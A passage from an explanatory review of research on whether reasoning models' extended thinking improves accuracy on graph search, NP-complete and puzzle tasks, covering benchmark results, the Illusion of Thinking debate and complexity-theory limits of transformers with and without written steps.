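The reasoning models found the shortest tour in 30% to 56% of cases, compared with 9% to 21% for the conventional models. Their advantage was clearest on the smaller graphs, and all the models struggled beyond 10 nodes. The reasoning models used more tokens as the graphs grew, but their token use levelled off at around 11 nodes while accuracy kept falling. The advantage also shrank for Qwen3-32B on the largest graphs in GrAlgoBench, but those graphs had about ten times as many nodes.

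### NP-complete problems and their polynomial-time twins

A fair test of complexity class would change only the class. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) comes close with P2NPCBench, a benchmark of 12 pairs of problems. Each pair matches an NP-complete problem with one that is solvable in polynomial time and differs in one structural detail. One pair compares colouring a graph with three colours and with two. Another compares finding a clique in any graph and in an interval graph, where the nodes are intervals on a line and edges join intervals that overlap.

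Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored an average of 35% on the NP-complete problems and 64% on their easier counterparts. Every model scored lower on the NP-complete problems. On colouring, the averages were 40% with three colours and 75% with two. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, scored 68% on the NP-complete problems and 94% on the counterparts.

Complexity class therefore seems to affect accuracy, but P2NPCBench cannot show whether it changes the benefit of thinking, because Sayeedi and colleagues ran each model with one group of settings and did not compare thinking on with thinking off.

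Unlike the models in the other studies, these wrote a Python program for each problem instead of solving a particular graph in text. The program had to pass every test, and some of the colouring tests used graphs with around 1,200 nodes that were deliberately close to the point where colouring becomes impossible. A correct method that works on ordinary graphs could still fail by being too slow. This makes the benchmark a much stricter test of the worst case than GrAlgoBench.

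About three-quarters of the failed tests on NP-complete problems were crashes or wrong answers, and nearly half of the crashes were syntax or indentation errors. Allowing the programs ten times as long raised the average score on these problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Some of the difference between the classes may reflect how hard the programs are to write correctly rather than how much computation the problems require.

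Familiar wording also explains part of the difference. Sayeedi and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite each problem to remove textbook clues without changing the answer.

| Version | NP-complete | Polynomial-time | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 86.0% | 24.6 |
| Final rewrite | 41.9% | 56.4% | 14.5 |

The difference also shrinks on the odds scale, from a factor of about 3.9 to 1.8, so the high starting score on the polynomial-time problems does not explain the shrinkage. The models apparently recognised many of the easier problems from their standard descriptions. Future comparisons with thinking on and off should include reworded problems, or they may partly measure how often a model can recall a known method.

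### Valid solutions and optimal solutions

A colouring is valid if no edge joins two nodes of the same colour, and anyone can check this by going through the edges once. Checking that a tour visits every node is just as easy. But no known method can quickly show, in every case, that no shorter tour exists.

Extended thinking may help more with finding valid solutions than optimal ones. A model that finds a conflict in its proposed colouring has a clear reason to try again, but if it proposes a tour that is 5% too long, it may find nothing wrong.

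Balachandran and colleagues use this argument to explain their results. Averaged over the models in each group, the reasoning models led by 59 percentage points on 3SAT (78% to 19%), where any valid solution was enough, but by only 32 points on tours (45% to 13%), where the solution had to be optimal. The lead is also larger on 3SAT when measured as an odds ratio, at about 15 compared with about 5 on tours.

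The results fit the argument but do not establish it, because the two problems also differed in other ways that affect difficulty. A 3SAT problem had at most 32,768 combinations of values, while the largest graphs had about 240 million tours. Some 3SAT problems also had no solution, which a model cannot confirm by checking one set of values.

Sampling up to 256 tours per graph raised GPT-4o's pass@k score from 42% to 95% on an easier set of graphs, but made little difference on a harder set. GPT-4o could evidently produce the best tour for most of the easier graphs, but a user without the answer key would still need a reliable way to recognise it.

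In P2NPCBench, seven of the NP-complete problems accept any valid solution, and the other five require an optimal one. Models average 40% on the first group and 29% on the second. On the polynomial-time counterparts, the averages are 63% and 65%. Requiring an optimal solution therefore seems to lower scores more when the problem is NP-complete, but this comparison covers only a few problems, all of which the models tackled by writing programs.

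One of those problems is to separate three or more nodes from each other by removing the set of edges with the lowest total weight. A common mistake is to find the lowest-weight set for each pair of nodes and combine these sets. The result is a valid solution because it separates all the nodes, but its total weight can be higher than necessary.

Only GrAlgoBench compares the same weights with thinking on and off. Thinking helped the model find optimal values, raising accuracy from 20% to 76% on cliques and from 44% to 80% on triangles. But the model gave only numbers as answers, so if the largest clique has five nodes and the model answers 4, we do not know whether it found a valid clique of four or miscounted.

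A better test would have one model produce complete tours with thinking on and off, then score each tour on whether it visits every node exactly once and how much longer it is than the shortest tour. Thinking might turn many poor tours into nearly optimal ones without changing the share that are exactly optimal, and the current scores would show no improvement.

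## Whether thinking helps on the easiest and hardest instances

In several of the comparisons so far, thinking helped most on problems of medium difficulty and less on the easiest and hardest ones. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used a similar pattern to argue that reasoning models have a built-in limit. They revised the paper after critics objected to several of its tests.

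Their argument has five premises:

- On easy puzzles, models without thinking do as well as thinking models or better, and use fewer tokens.
- On puzzles of medium difficulty, thinking models do better, and the gap widens.
- Beyond a certain size, which depends on the model, both kinds of model fail completely.
- Near that size, thinking models start to write less, although they have plenty of tokens left.
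- Giving a model the solution method does not change the size at which it fails.

They conclude that thinking delays failure without removing its cause, and that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The claims about easy, medium and hard puzzles would not prove such a barrier exists even if they were all true. Ceiling and floor effects would produce the same pattern if thinking simply let a model handle larger problems, as it did in GrAlgoBench. The case for a barrier depends mainly on the claims about falling effort and unhelpful methods.

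### Four puzzles as graph searches

Each puzzle is a search through a graph in which every arrangement of the pieces is a node, every legal move is an edge, and a solution is a path from the starting arrangement to the goal. In GrAlgoBench the models read a list of edges, but here they had to work out each node's neighbours from the rules.

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one.
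- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and the two colours have to swap sides. Checkers can slide or jump forward but never go back, so a wrong move can lead to a dead end.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks and can move only the top block of a stack.

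The table gives the approximate sizes at which the thinking models' accuracy fell to or near zero. The numbers of arrangements follow from the rules.

| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Arrangements | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 or 9 disks | 6,561 or 19,683 | 255 or 511 moves |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 630 | 24 moves |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | at most 128 | 11 moves |
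| Blocks World | 30 blocks | about 10^35 | at least 45 moves |

Neither solution length nor graph size predicts where the models failed. They solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, but consistently failed a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. Tower of Hanoi also has a well-known recursive method that determines every move, so a model that remembers it does not need to search.

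### Equal token budgets

The main comparisons use two pairs of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is tested with thinking on and off, using the same weights, while DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are related models with different weights. The version for the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025 adds a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. In that version, Shojaee and colleagues also reply to critics in an appendix, but they describe the same pattern on easy, medium and hard puzzles as before.

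Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program replayed its moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues report 25 samples for each model at each size, but R1's score of 18.2% at eight disks is impossible with exactly 25 samples, because each would count for 4 percentage points. They removed responses that did not follow the required format, which may explain the discrepancy, but they do not report how many.

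They compared the models on accuracy at each puzzle size and on pass@k with the same total number of tokens for both models, which gives the non-thinking model more attempts. For example, if a thinking model uses 15,000 tokens per attempt and a non-thinking model uses 1,500, then a total of 60,000 tokens allows 4 attempts by the thinking model and 40 by the non-thinking one. Pass@k is a reasonable measure here because a user can replay each list of moves to see which one works.

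With equal budgets, the non-thinking models did better on easy puzzles and the thinking models did better on medium ones. Both kinds still failed on hard puzzles when given extra attempts. A model can do better at an equal budget just because each attempt uses less of it, which leaves room for more attempts. But Shojaee and colleagues also compared accuracy directly, and report that the non-thinking models were at least as accurate on easy puzzles.

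The researchers had already made the same comparison on mathematics problems. With equal budgets, thinking and non-thinking models scored similarly on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but thinking models did better on AIME 2024 and had a larger lead on AIME 2025. The widening gap could mean that thinking helps more on harder problems, or that the models had seen more of the older problems in training. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was not harder. Puzzles whose size the researchers control reduce this uncertainty.

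### Answers that are too long to write

Before the largest disk in Tower of Hanoi can move, all the others have to move to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then:

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1

The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, and each further disk roughly doubles that number. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate that a model needs about 8 tokens to write one move. At that rate, the list of moves for 13 disks exceeds the 64,000-token limit, so no model could have written it in full. An earlier comment by Lawsen (2025) also argued that token limits caused some of the failures.

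The last column of the table concerns a separate objection, that small errors add up. It is based on the assumption that a model solves 95% of five-disk puzzles and has the same error rate per move at every puzzle size.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Expected accuracy at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 248 | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,016 | 81% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 18% |
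| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | under 0.1% |

In reply, Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. They should probably have removed the 12-disk puzzles too. Their prompt told the models to write out the complete list of moves for every attempt in their thinking and then again in the answer. With 12 disks, one attempt and its final copy would take about 65,500 tokens.

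The output limit still doesn't explain the collapse at eight or nine disks, where one list takes only 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. The first illegal move also came early, typically around move 40 or 50 out of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 out of 1,023 with ten. A model that had run out of room would have written correct moves until it stopped.

Rameshkumar and colleagues designed their lookahead test partly to avoid this problem. They chose path-finding because an algorithm can solve it in time proportional to the size of the graph, so neither the search nor the answer grows exponentially. A path of 200 nodes should take at most a few thousand tokens to write. R1's accuracy still dropped abruptly at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, so a reasoning model's accuracy can collapse even when the answer is easily short enough to write out in full.

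### Small errors that add up

Even a very reliable model will eventually make a mistake if the list of moves is long enough. Khan and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete all 8,191 moves of the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi only 44% of the time.

This also makes a gradual decline look like a sudden one. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of a perfect answer. A model with 80% accuracy at one size would drop to about 64%, 41%, 17% and 3% as four more disks are added one at a time, with no change in its error rate per move.

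R1's results at eight and nine disks fit this account. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks implies an error rate of about 0.7% per move, which would give a success rate of about 3% at nine disks. R1 scored zero there, but with a 3% chance of success, 25 attempts would all fail more than 40% of the time.

Claude's results do not fit a constant error rate per move. With thinking on, it was nearly perfect at five disks. If that means 95% accuracy, a constant rate predicts 66% at eight disks (see table), but Claude's accuracy there was close to zero. Its error rate must therefore have risen with the number of disks. The positions of its mistakes also suggest that the rate varied, since it made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

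Shojaee and colleagues replied to a related objection by running R1 at temperature zero, where it failed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random sampling as the main cause of the collapse, but not accumulated errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong. Claude's results are a better answer to Khan and colleagues.

### River crossings with no solution

The original River Crossing test included unsolvable puzzles. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three people. A model that correctly called such a puzzle impossible would still have failed it. Lawsen's comment also raised this problem.

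Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They acknowledge that puzzles with six or more need a boat that holds four, which changes the problem considerably. They also point out that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

That reply is enough to defend the claim that the models fail on solvable puzzles. But it leaves only a few puzzle sizes, and the boat's capacity rises from two to three when the number of pairs rises from three to four. River Crossing can therefore show where a model fails, but it is a poor test of how accuracy changes with size.

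### Less thinking on harder puzzles

The thinking models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, until around the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to use fewer, although they were mostly well below the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues think this suggests a limit on how well thinking can scale with difficulty.

A simpler explanation, that models may give up on problems that clearly need very long answers, could account for the results on Tower of Hanoi but probably not for the whole pattern. Shojaee and colleagues found it in most of their 12 combinations of three models and four puzzles. Only three of the 12 involve Tower of Hanoi, and the answers to the other puzzles are much shorter.

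A model that stops early may still be able to continue. Training may have discouraged long attempts at very hard problems because they rarely earn a reward, in which case different training could change this behavior. Researchers could test whether stopping early lowers accuracy by making a model continue past its usual stopping point.

On puzzles they failed, the thinking models made more correct moves before their first mistake than the non-thinking models, averaged across all sizes. But at sizes where neither version solved any puzzles, the non-thinking version sometimes got further, a difference that their equal scores of 0% don't show.

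### Giving the model the method

Finding a solution should take more work than following one, so Shojaee and colleagues included pseudocode for the solution in some prompts. The models still failed at roughly the same problem sizes, which suggested that they had trouble carrying out the steps as well as finding them.

Critics replied that the models probably already knew the method for Tower of Hanoi, so writing it in the prompt gave them nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no clear improvement.

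The Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a backtracking search, which tries each checker in turn and goes back after a dead end, so it does not specify which move to make. A model that follows it still has to explore many of the possible arrangements and remember which ones it has tried. The test would be more informative if the pseudocode determined every move, as it does for Tower of Hanoi.

The result for Tower of Hanoi is more convincing. If the models already knew the method, their failure at eight or nine disks is hard to explain as a failure to find a plan. Khan and colleagues agree that the models had trouble with execution, but attribute this to the test, which required the models to carry out every step in text.

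### Tools

Khan and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4o, access to Python. Both then solved river-crossing puzzles with up to five pairs. With 20 pairs and a four-person boat, GPT-4o gave an invalid plan. o4-mini's first plan was also flawed, but it found the flaw by simulating the plan and then produced a correct one.

These results show that a model can fail a puzzle in text and still be able to solve it. But they come from individual conversations, with no success rates over repeated attempts. Without tools, o4-mini failed on every nontrivial puzzle and sometimes declared solvable ones "logically impossible". That supports the original finding about what models can do in text alone.

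Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning rather than obtain answers. Programs for these puzzles are widely available, so a model could write one from memory without working through the puzzle. They compare their approach to a mathematics exam that bans software.

Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. Letting the model use code makes sense when the goal is a river-crossing plan. Measuring what the thinking passage contributes requires comparing the same model with thinking on and off under the same rules about tools, which Khan and colleagues do not do.

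The evidence as a whole supports the claim that early-2025 models collapsed on these puzzles, and the output limit is not the main reason. It does not show that the barrier is fundamental, because a stronger model in the same family handled much larger problems before it failed. On GrAlgoBench, the threshold size of the Qwen3-235B Thinking model was more than twice that of Qwen3-32B with thinking on.

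### Easy problems where thinking helps

The claim about easy puzzles does not hold for all small graphs. On GrAlgoBench's smallest graphs, thinking added 22 points to Qwen3-32B's accuracy and 35 to Qwen3-8B's. Even these graphs required the models to count, compare or search through about 18 edges, and they often made mistakes without thinking.

The puzzles can be very easy. Tower of Hanoi with two disks takes three moves, and the prompt contains a worked example with three disks. When a model can already solve a problem without thinking, thinking can't improve the result much. Small differences are also hard to measure, because with 25 samples, scores of 96% and 100% differ by a single response.

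Thinking mainly wasted tokens on the easiest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude often reached a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. In one example with two disks, it immediately found the right three moves and then repeated them six times. This was partly because of the prompt, where the line describing the goal seems to have been garbled, with one disk missing. Claude kept returning to that line to work out what it meant.

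Thinking also does not guarantee a correct answer to an easy puzzle. In a river crossing with only two pairs, Claude rejected several legal moves because it misapplied the rule about agents. It then declared that a plan breaking the rule was correct.

### Easy problems where thinking hurts

Thinking sometimes makes a model less accurate on an easy task. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on simple questions about letters, such as how many characters a word has or whether it is a palindrome. It tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B with thinking on and off.

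The table shows Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on 800 palindrome questions. Some prompts included one or four example questions with their answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking on | Thinking off | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 91.9% | +3.6 |
| 1 | 81.9% | 89.9% | −8.0 |
| 4 | 88.6% | 95.2% | −6.6 |

Thinking helped when the prompt had no examples and hurt when it had one or four. With four examples, the loss is too large to be due to chance. The published figures imply that 55 questions were answered correctly only with thinking off, and 2 only with thinking on.

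Nearly all the extra mistakes were palindromes that the model failed to recognise. With four examples, thinking lowered its accuracy on palindromes from 91% to 77%, while accuracy on other strings stayed at almost 100%. Every response contained a readable answer, so the token limit cannot explain this loss, though it probably explains some of the losses in *Thinking Inertia*.

Larni and colleagues suggest that the reasoning interferes with a decision the model can already make directly. The examples may also contribute, since the loss appears only when they are present. Each example gives a question and then immediately its answer, which could lead the model to reason less carefully. All runs used a temperature of zero, which may also have made the reasoning worse. Repeating the test at a higher temperature, and with examples that include worked steps, would help separate these explanations.

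Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with thinking on and off on the four easiest tasks, so switching thinking off does not always lower scores, even on simple questions about letters. Thinking also made no difference to Qwen3.6-27B on the hardest task, which was to copy out the characters between two given positions in a text of 200 to 500 words. With four examples in the prompt, the model scored 0% in both modes.

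Whether thinking helps on an easy problem depends less on the problem's size than on how reliably the model can solve it without thinking. Palindromes and small graphs are both easy for a person, but they place different demands on a model. With thinking off, Qwen3.6-27B got up to 95% of the palindromes right, even though it had to reply with only the answer. Qwen3-32B with thinking off could write worked steps on GrAlgoBench and still failed on about a quarter of the smallest graphs.

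### Tests from late 2026

The models in *The Illusion of Thinking* are now old, so the problem sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to current models. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports a small test, run in November 2026, of GPT-6 Astra on eight textbook algorithms, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and Prim's algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The inputs had 16 or 64 items, and the model had no tools.

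The design avoids the main problem with Tower of Hanoi because answers grow slowly with the input and the limit was 128,000 tokens. For depth-first search, for example, the model names one parent for each node. Each prompt included two solved problems of the same kind and size.

The test had only eight questions for each algorithm at each size. On a task with a single answer, such as binary search, a model could get all eight right even if its true accuracy were as low as 63%. Reasoning effort was always set to "high", so the test cannot show how much thinking contributed. Mohsenvand calls the test a probe rather than a survey and gives the scores in a supplementary note.

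The same paper does compare answers with and without written steps for an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It used CLUTRR, a set of family stories in which a chain of 2 to 10 relations links two people. A question might ask how two characters are related when the story mentions only a brother, a mother and a grandson. Answering it requires finding a path through a graph in which people are the nodes and family relations are the edges.

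Qwen2.5-7B got 31.3% of the 1,048 stories right when it answered in one word, and 33.3% when it could first write up to 768 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning made almost no difference, even though the model had plenty of room to improve.

Much of the difficulty was in reading the stories. When Mohsenvand asked the model about individual pairs of people, it named a relation for 31% of the pairs that the story did not relate. Even a perfect search will give the wrong answer if the graph contains such false relations. A small network that Mohsenvand trained to combine relations solved 1,039 of the 1,048 stories when it received the correct graph, but at most 56.5% when it relied on Qwen2.5-7B's reading.

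## Why writing out steps extends what a transformer can compute

In most of the comparisons so far, thinking let a model handle larger problems before it failed. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, partly explains this. Nearly all language models are transformers, and a transformer can carry out only a limited number of successive operations before it produces a token, so writing more tokens lets it carry out more of these operations.

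In the theory, a token counts the same whether it appears in the thinking passage or in the answer. The results about models without written steps therefore apply when a model gives only its final answer, but not when a model with thinking switched off writes out its whole search in the answer.

### One pass through the layers

Each layer of a transformer gathers information from different positions in the text and passes its results to the next layer. A layer processes all positions in parallel, so it can look up hundreds of edges at once. But it cannot use the result of one lookup to choose another, because that result becomes available only in the next layer.

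Theorists model this as a circuit, a network of simple gates that turn input bits into output bits. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits can solve it with a depth that stays the same for inputs of any length and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each gate can read any number of inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists counting, multiplication, division and sorting among the tasks these circuits can do.

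A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this before studying written steps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and numbers whose bit length grows with the logarithm of the text's length (about 17 for 100,000 tokens). The network stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the input's length, and *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) notes that it therefore cannot solve graph connectivity.

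### Connectivity and the unproved conjectures

That last claim depends on a conjecture, because nobody has proved that connectivity lies outside TC0. The evidence comes from larger classes:

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

"A ⊆ B" means that every problem in class A is also in class B. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. L contains those that a program can solve with very little memory, enough for a few node numbers but not for the set of visited nodes. NL is similar, but the program may also guess, and it succeeds if any sequence of guesses works. Such a program can solve reachability in a directed graph by keeping only the current node in memory and guessing which edge to take next. NC1 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates read two inputs each and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

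A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. If TC0 circuits could solve a complete problem, they could solve every other problem in the class.

| Problem | Complete for | A bare answer cannot always be right if |
|---|---|---|
| Combining a sequence of shuffles of five objects | NC1 | NC1 is larger than TC0 |
| Undirected connectivity | L | TC0 does not contain all of L |
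| Directed reachability | NL | TC0 does not contain all of NL |
| Working out the output of a given circuit | P | P is larger than TC0 |

Most theorists expect all four conditions to hold. He and colleagues still listed the first as open in September 2026.

One version of the limit does not depend on an unproven conjecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that store every number with a fixed number of bits and round after each operation, as real models do. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems in AC0, a class like TC0 but without majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute whether a long string of bits has an even number of 1s.

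Checking whether the number of 1s is even can also be written as a connectivity problem. Suppose we draw an upper and a lower node before the first bit and after every bit. Each 0 joins the upper node before it to the upper node after it, and the lower node to the lower node. Each 1 joins upper to lower and lower to upper. The first upper node then has a path to the last upper node exactly when the number of 1s is even. These transformers therefore can't solve connectivity on long enough inputs either, unless they write out intermediate steps.

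If each column has five nodes instead of two, the drawing represents a sequence of shuffles of five objects, and tracking one object means following one path. Several experiments on writing out steps use this shuffling problem, so they also test path-following.

### What each written token adds

Each token a model writes is fed back in at the first layer, so every layer can build on it. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero. In their proof, the model computes one gate of a circuit per token, looking up the gate's two inputs among earlier values and writing the gate's output. With T tokens, it can simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep. Merrill and Sabharwal use a similar idea to simulate a general-purpose computer, one operation per token.

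The gain depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input, n. The second column leaves out constant factors.

| Written steps | Tokens at n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only problems in TC0 |
| log n | 10 | still only problems in TC0 |
| n | 1,000 | also any problem that a single scan with a fixed amount of memory can solve, such as combining shuffles |
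| n² | 1,000,000 | also directed reachability |
| any fixed power of n | depends on the power | exactly the problems in P |

Writing out a logarithmic number of steps doesn't extend what a transformer can compute, because a circuit can check every possible passage in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. If each token is one of two symbols, ten tokens can form only 1,024 passages, but 1,000 tokens can form about 10^301, which is far too many to check this way.

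The number of steps in the table is enough for each problem, but not always necessary. For connectivity, the theorems show that a logarithmic number of steps is too few if the conjectures hold. They leave open whether a number between that and n² would be enough.

These constructions also make idealised assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention divides evenly among the best-matching positions, and they slightly generalise how layers rescale their inputs. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) points out that constructions in this line of work need either numerical precision or internal vector size to grow with the input, and a context window that holds the entire passage. Li and colleagues also allow a different network for each input length.

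Tokens add further stages of computation only if their content depends on earlier results. A row of dots gives the layers more positions to work on in parallel, but no further stages. Li and colleagues use this to explain why the dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment did not help. Training a model to use the dots could help with problems that are easy to do in parallel but, if the conjectures hold, not with long sequences of dependent steps.

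He and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to combine shuffles. There were 60 possible answers, so guessing would be right 1.7% of the time. When the models wrote the running result after each shuffle, they solved every tested length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

### A path of 16 edges

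Suppose a directed path runs from node 0 to node 16, with one edge from each node to the next, and the edges appear in shuffled order. Is node 16 reachable from node 0?

The written method follows one edge at a time. The model looks up the edge that starts at node 0 and writes "1", then looks up the edge that starts at node 1 and writes "2", and so on. The method takes 16 lookups, and each depends on the one before.

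Repeated doubling needs only four rounds. Instead of following one path from the start, it works out which nodes can reach which others, for all pairs at once. In each round, it applies the same rule:

i reaches j if there is a node k such that i reaches k and k reaches j

The facts on the right come from the previous round, so the longest path the method can cover doubles each time.

| Round | Longest path covered | Fact about node 0 | Combined from | Connected pairs found so far |
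|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 edge | 0 reaches 1 | the edge list | 16 |
| 1 | 2 edges | 0 reaches 2 | 0 to 1, 1 to 2 | 31 |
| 2 | 4 edges | 0 reaches 4 | 0 to 2, 2 to 4 | 58 |
| 3 | 8 edges | 0 reaches 8 | 0 to 4, 4 to 8 | 100 |
| 4 | 16 edges | 0 reaches 16 | 0 to 8, 8 to 16 | 136 |

The last round depends on an earlier round's finding that node 8 reaches node 16. It is not known in advance which of these facts will be needed, so the method computes all of them. With 17 nodes, the method must check 17³ = 4,913 combinations of i, k and j in every round, or nearly 20,000 over four rounds, compared with 16 lookups for the written method.

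Doubling therefore saves time only if the checks run in parallel. A model that wrote down the new facts one at a time would write 120 facts instead of 16 node names.

The difference in rounds grows with path length. Following a path of 1,024 edges takes 1,024 dependent lookups but only 10 rounds of doubling.

### More layers instead of written steps

Since a layer works in parallel, a transformer could run one round of doubling in a small, fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that two layers per round are enough, plus 18 layers for preparing the input and reading off the result. A transformer can then solve connectivity for n nodes, in directed or undirected graphs, if its number of layers is at least:

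18 + 2 × log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up

By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes. The 64 layers of Qwen3-32B would be enough for about 8.4 million.

But the construction needs n³ blank tokens after the graph, because it stores the result for each combination of i, k and j at a separate position in the text. The largest graphs in Zheng and colleagues' equality task have 144 nodes, which would require almost 3 million blank tokens. The input must also give the graph as a full grid of 0s and 1s for all pairs of nodes, and some attention heads must be able to read later positions, which ordinary language models do not allow. The result shows that layers can in principle compute what written steps would, but it doesn't describe what Qwen3-32B does with an edge list.

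Merrill and Sabharwal used the shuffling problem to test whether training can find solutions that use depth this efficiently. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles and recorded the longest sequence that each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Adding about five layers doubled that length, while doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. These figures come from the best of several training runs at each size, so a typical run would have done worse.

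Extra depth cannot replace written steps for every problem. A transformer that writes out a polynomial number of steps can solve problems that are complete for P, such as computing the output of a given circuit. A network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length cannot, unless every problem in P can be solved efficiently in parallel.

### Hidden and written computation

Some experimental models add depth by running the same layers repeatedly before they write anything. A looped transformer feeds its entire output back in as input, while a method called Coconut feeds back one internal vector in place of a token. Thinking that a provider hides from the user is different, because the model still writes it as tokens.

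Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, describe a computation as a graph in which each node is an operation and each edge carries a result to a later operation. Written steps handle the operations one by one, so more operations require more steps. Hidden iterations handle all operations at the same level together, and their number grows only with the longest chain of dependent operations. In the doubling example, written steps take thousands of checks, while hidden iterations take four rounds.

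Hidden computation can solve problems that written steps cannot when both use the same number of iterations and that number grows as a power of log n. This separation again depends on conjectures about circuits, and it requires a network large enough to hold all the parallel results.

Xu and Sato trained models on directed reachability and other tasks. The table gives their accuracy on graphs of size 32.

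| Hidden iterations | Accuracy | Written steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.8% | 8 | 81.0% |
| 4 | 95.8% | 16 | 81.4% |
| 6 | 99.0% | 32 | 88.2% |
| 8 | 99.0% | 64 | 100% |

The looped model needed far fewer iterations to get above 95%, as the theory predicts. But one hidden iteration takes more computation than one written step, because it recomputes every position in the text, while a written step reuses stored results. Xu and Sato argue that the two take similar time on modern hardware. Doubling the written steps from 8 to 16 barely changed the scores near 81%, so those scores may reflect lucky guesses more than partial searches.

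Written steps have an advantage over hidden iterations on problems that call for random trials. A model that samples its tokens can write out many random attempts and combine the results, for example to estimate how many valid colourings a graph has. Hidden iterations always produce the same result from the same input. Xu and Sato prove that written steps can approximate some counts that hidden iterations cannot, provided that randomness makes some counting problems easier. That assumption is also unproved.

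### One long chain or many short ones

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let Me Think!* that, for connectivity, several short attempts that can run at the same time sometimes cannot replace one long attempt. In their version of the problem, a start node is connected to exactly one of two targets, and the model must name the right one. A path that proves the answer therefore always exists, and guessing is right half the time.

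One chain of polynomial length can solve every such problem by searching the graph. Suppose a model instead writes many chains, each limited to a fixed number of tokens, and takes a majority vote. Each short chain is still within TC0, and the vote adds only one majority gate, so the whole procedure is also within TC0. If TC0 does not contain all of L, no polynomial number of votes is enough, and for infinitely many sizes there is a graph on which the vote does barely better than a coin toss.

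This is a worst-case result. It guarantees that voting fails on at least one graph at each of those sizes, but voting could still work on most of the others. It also covers only chains whose length stays fixed as the graph grows.

To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step reveals the neighbours of one node. Suppose the graph consists of two separate paths of 16 edges each, with randomly named nodes. Following the path from the start takes at most 16 lookups and always gives the right answer. With seven or fewer lookups, the chance of a right answer is exactly 50%. Whichever nodes the solver looks up, both paths will have an unread edge at the same distance from the start, so the pieces on either side could join in either of two ways.

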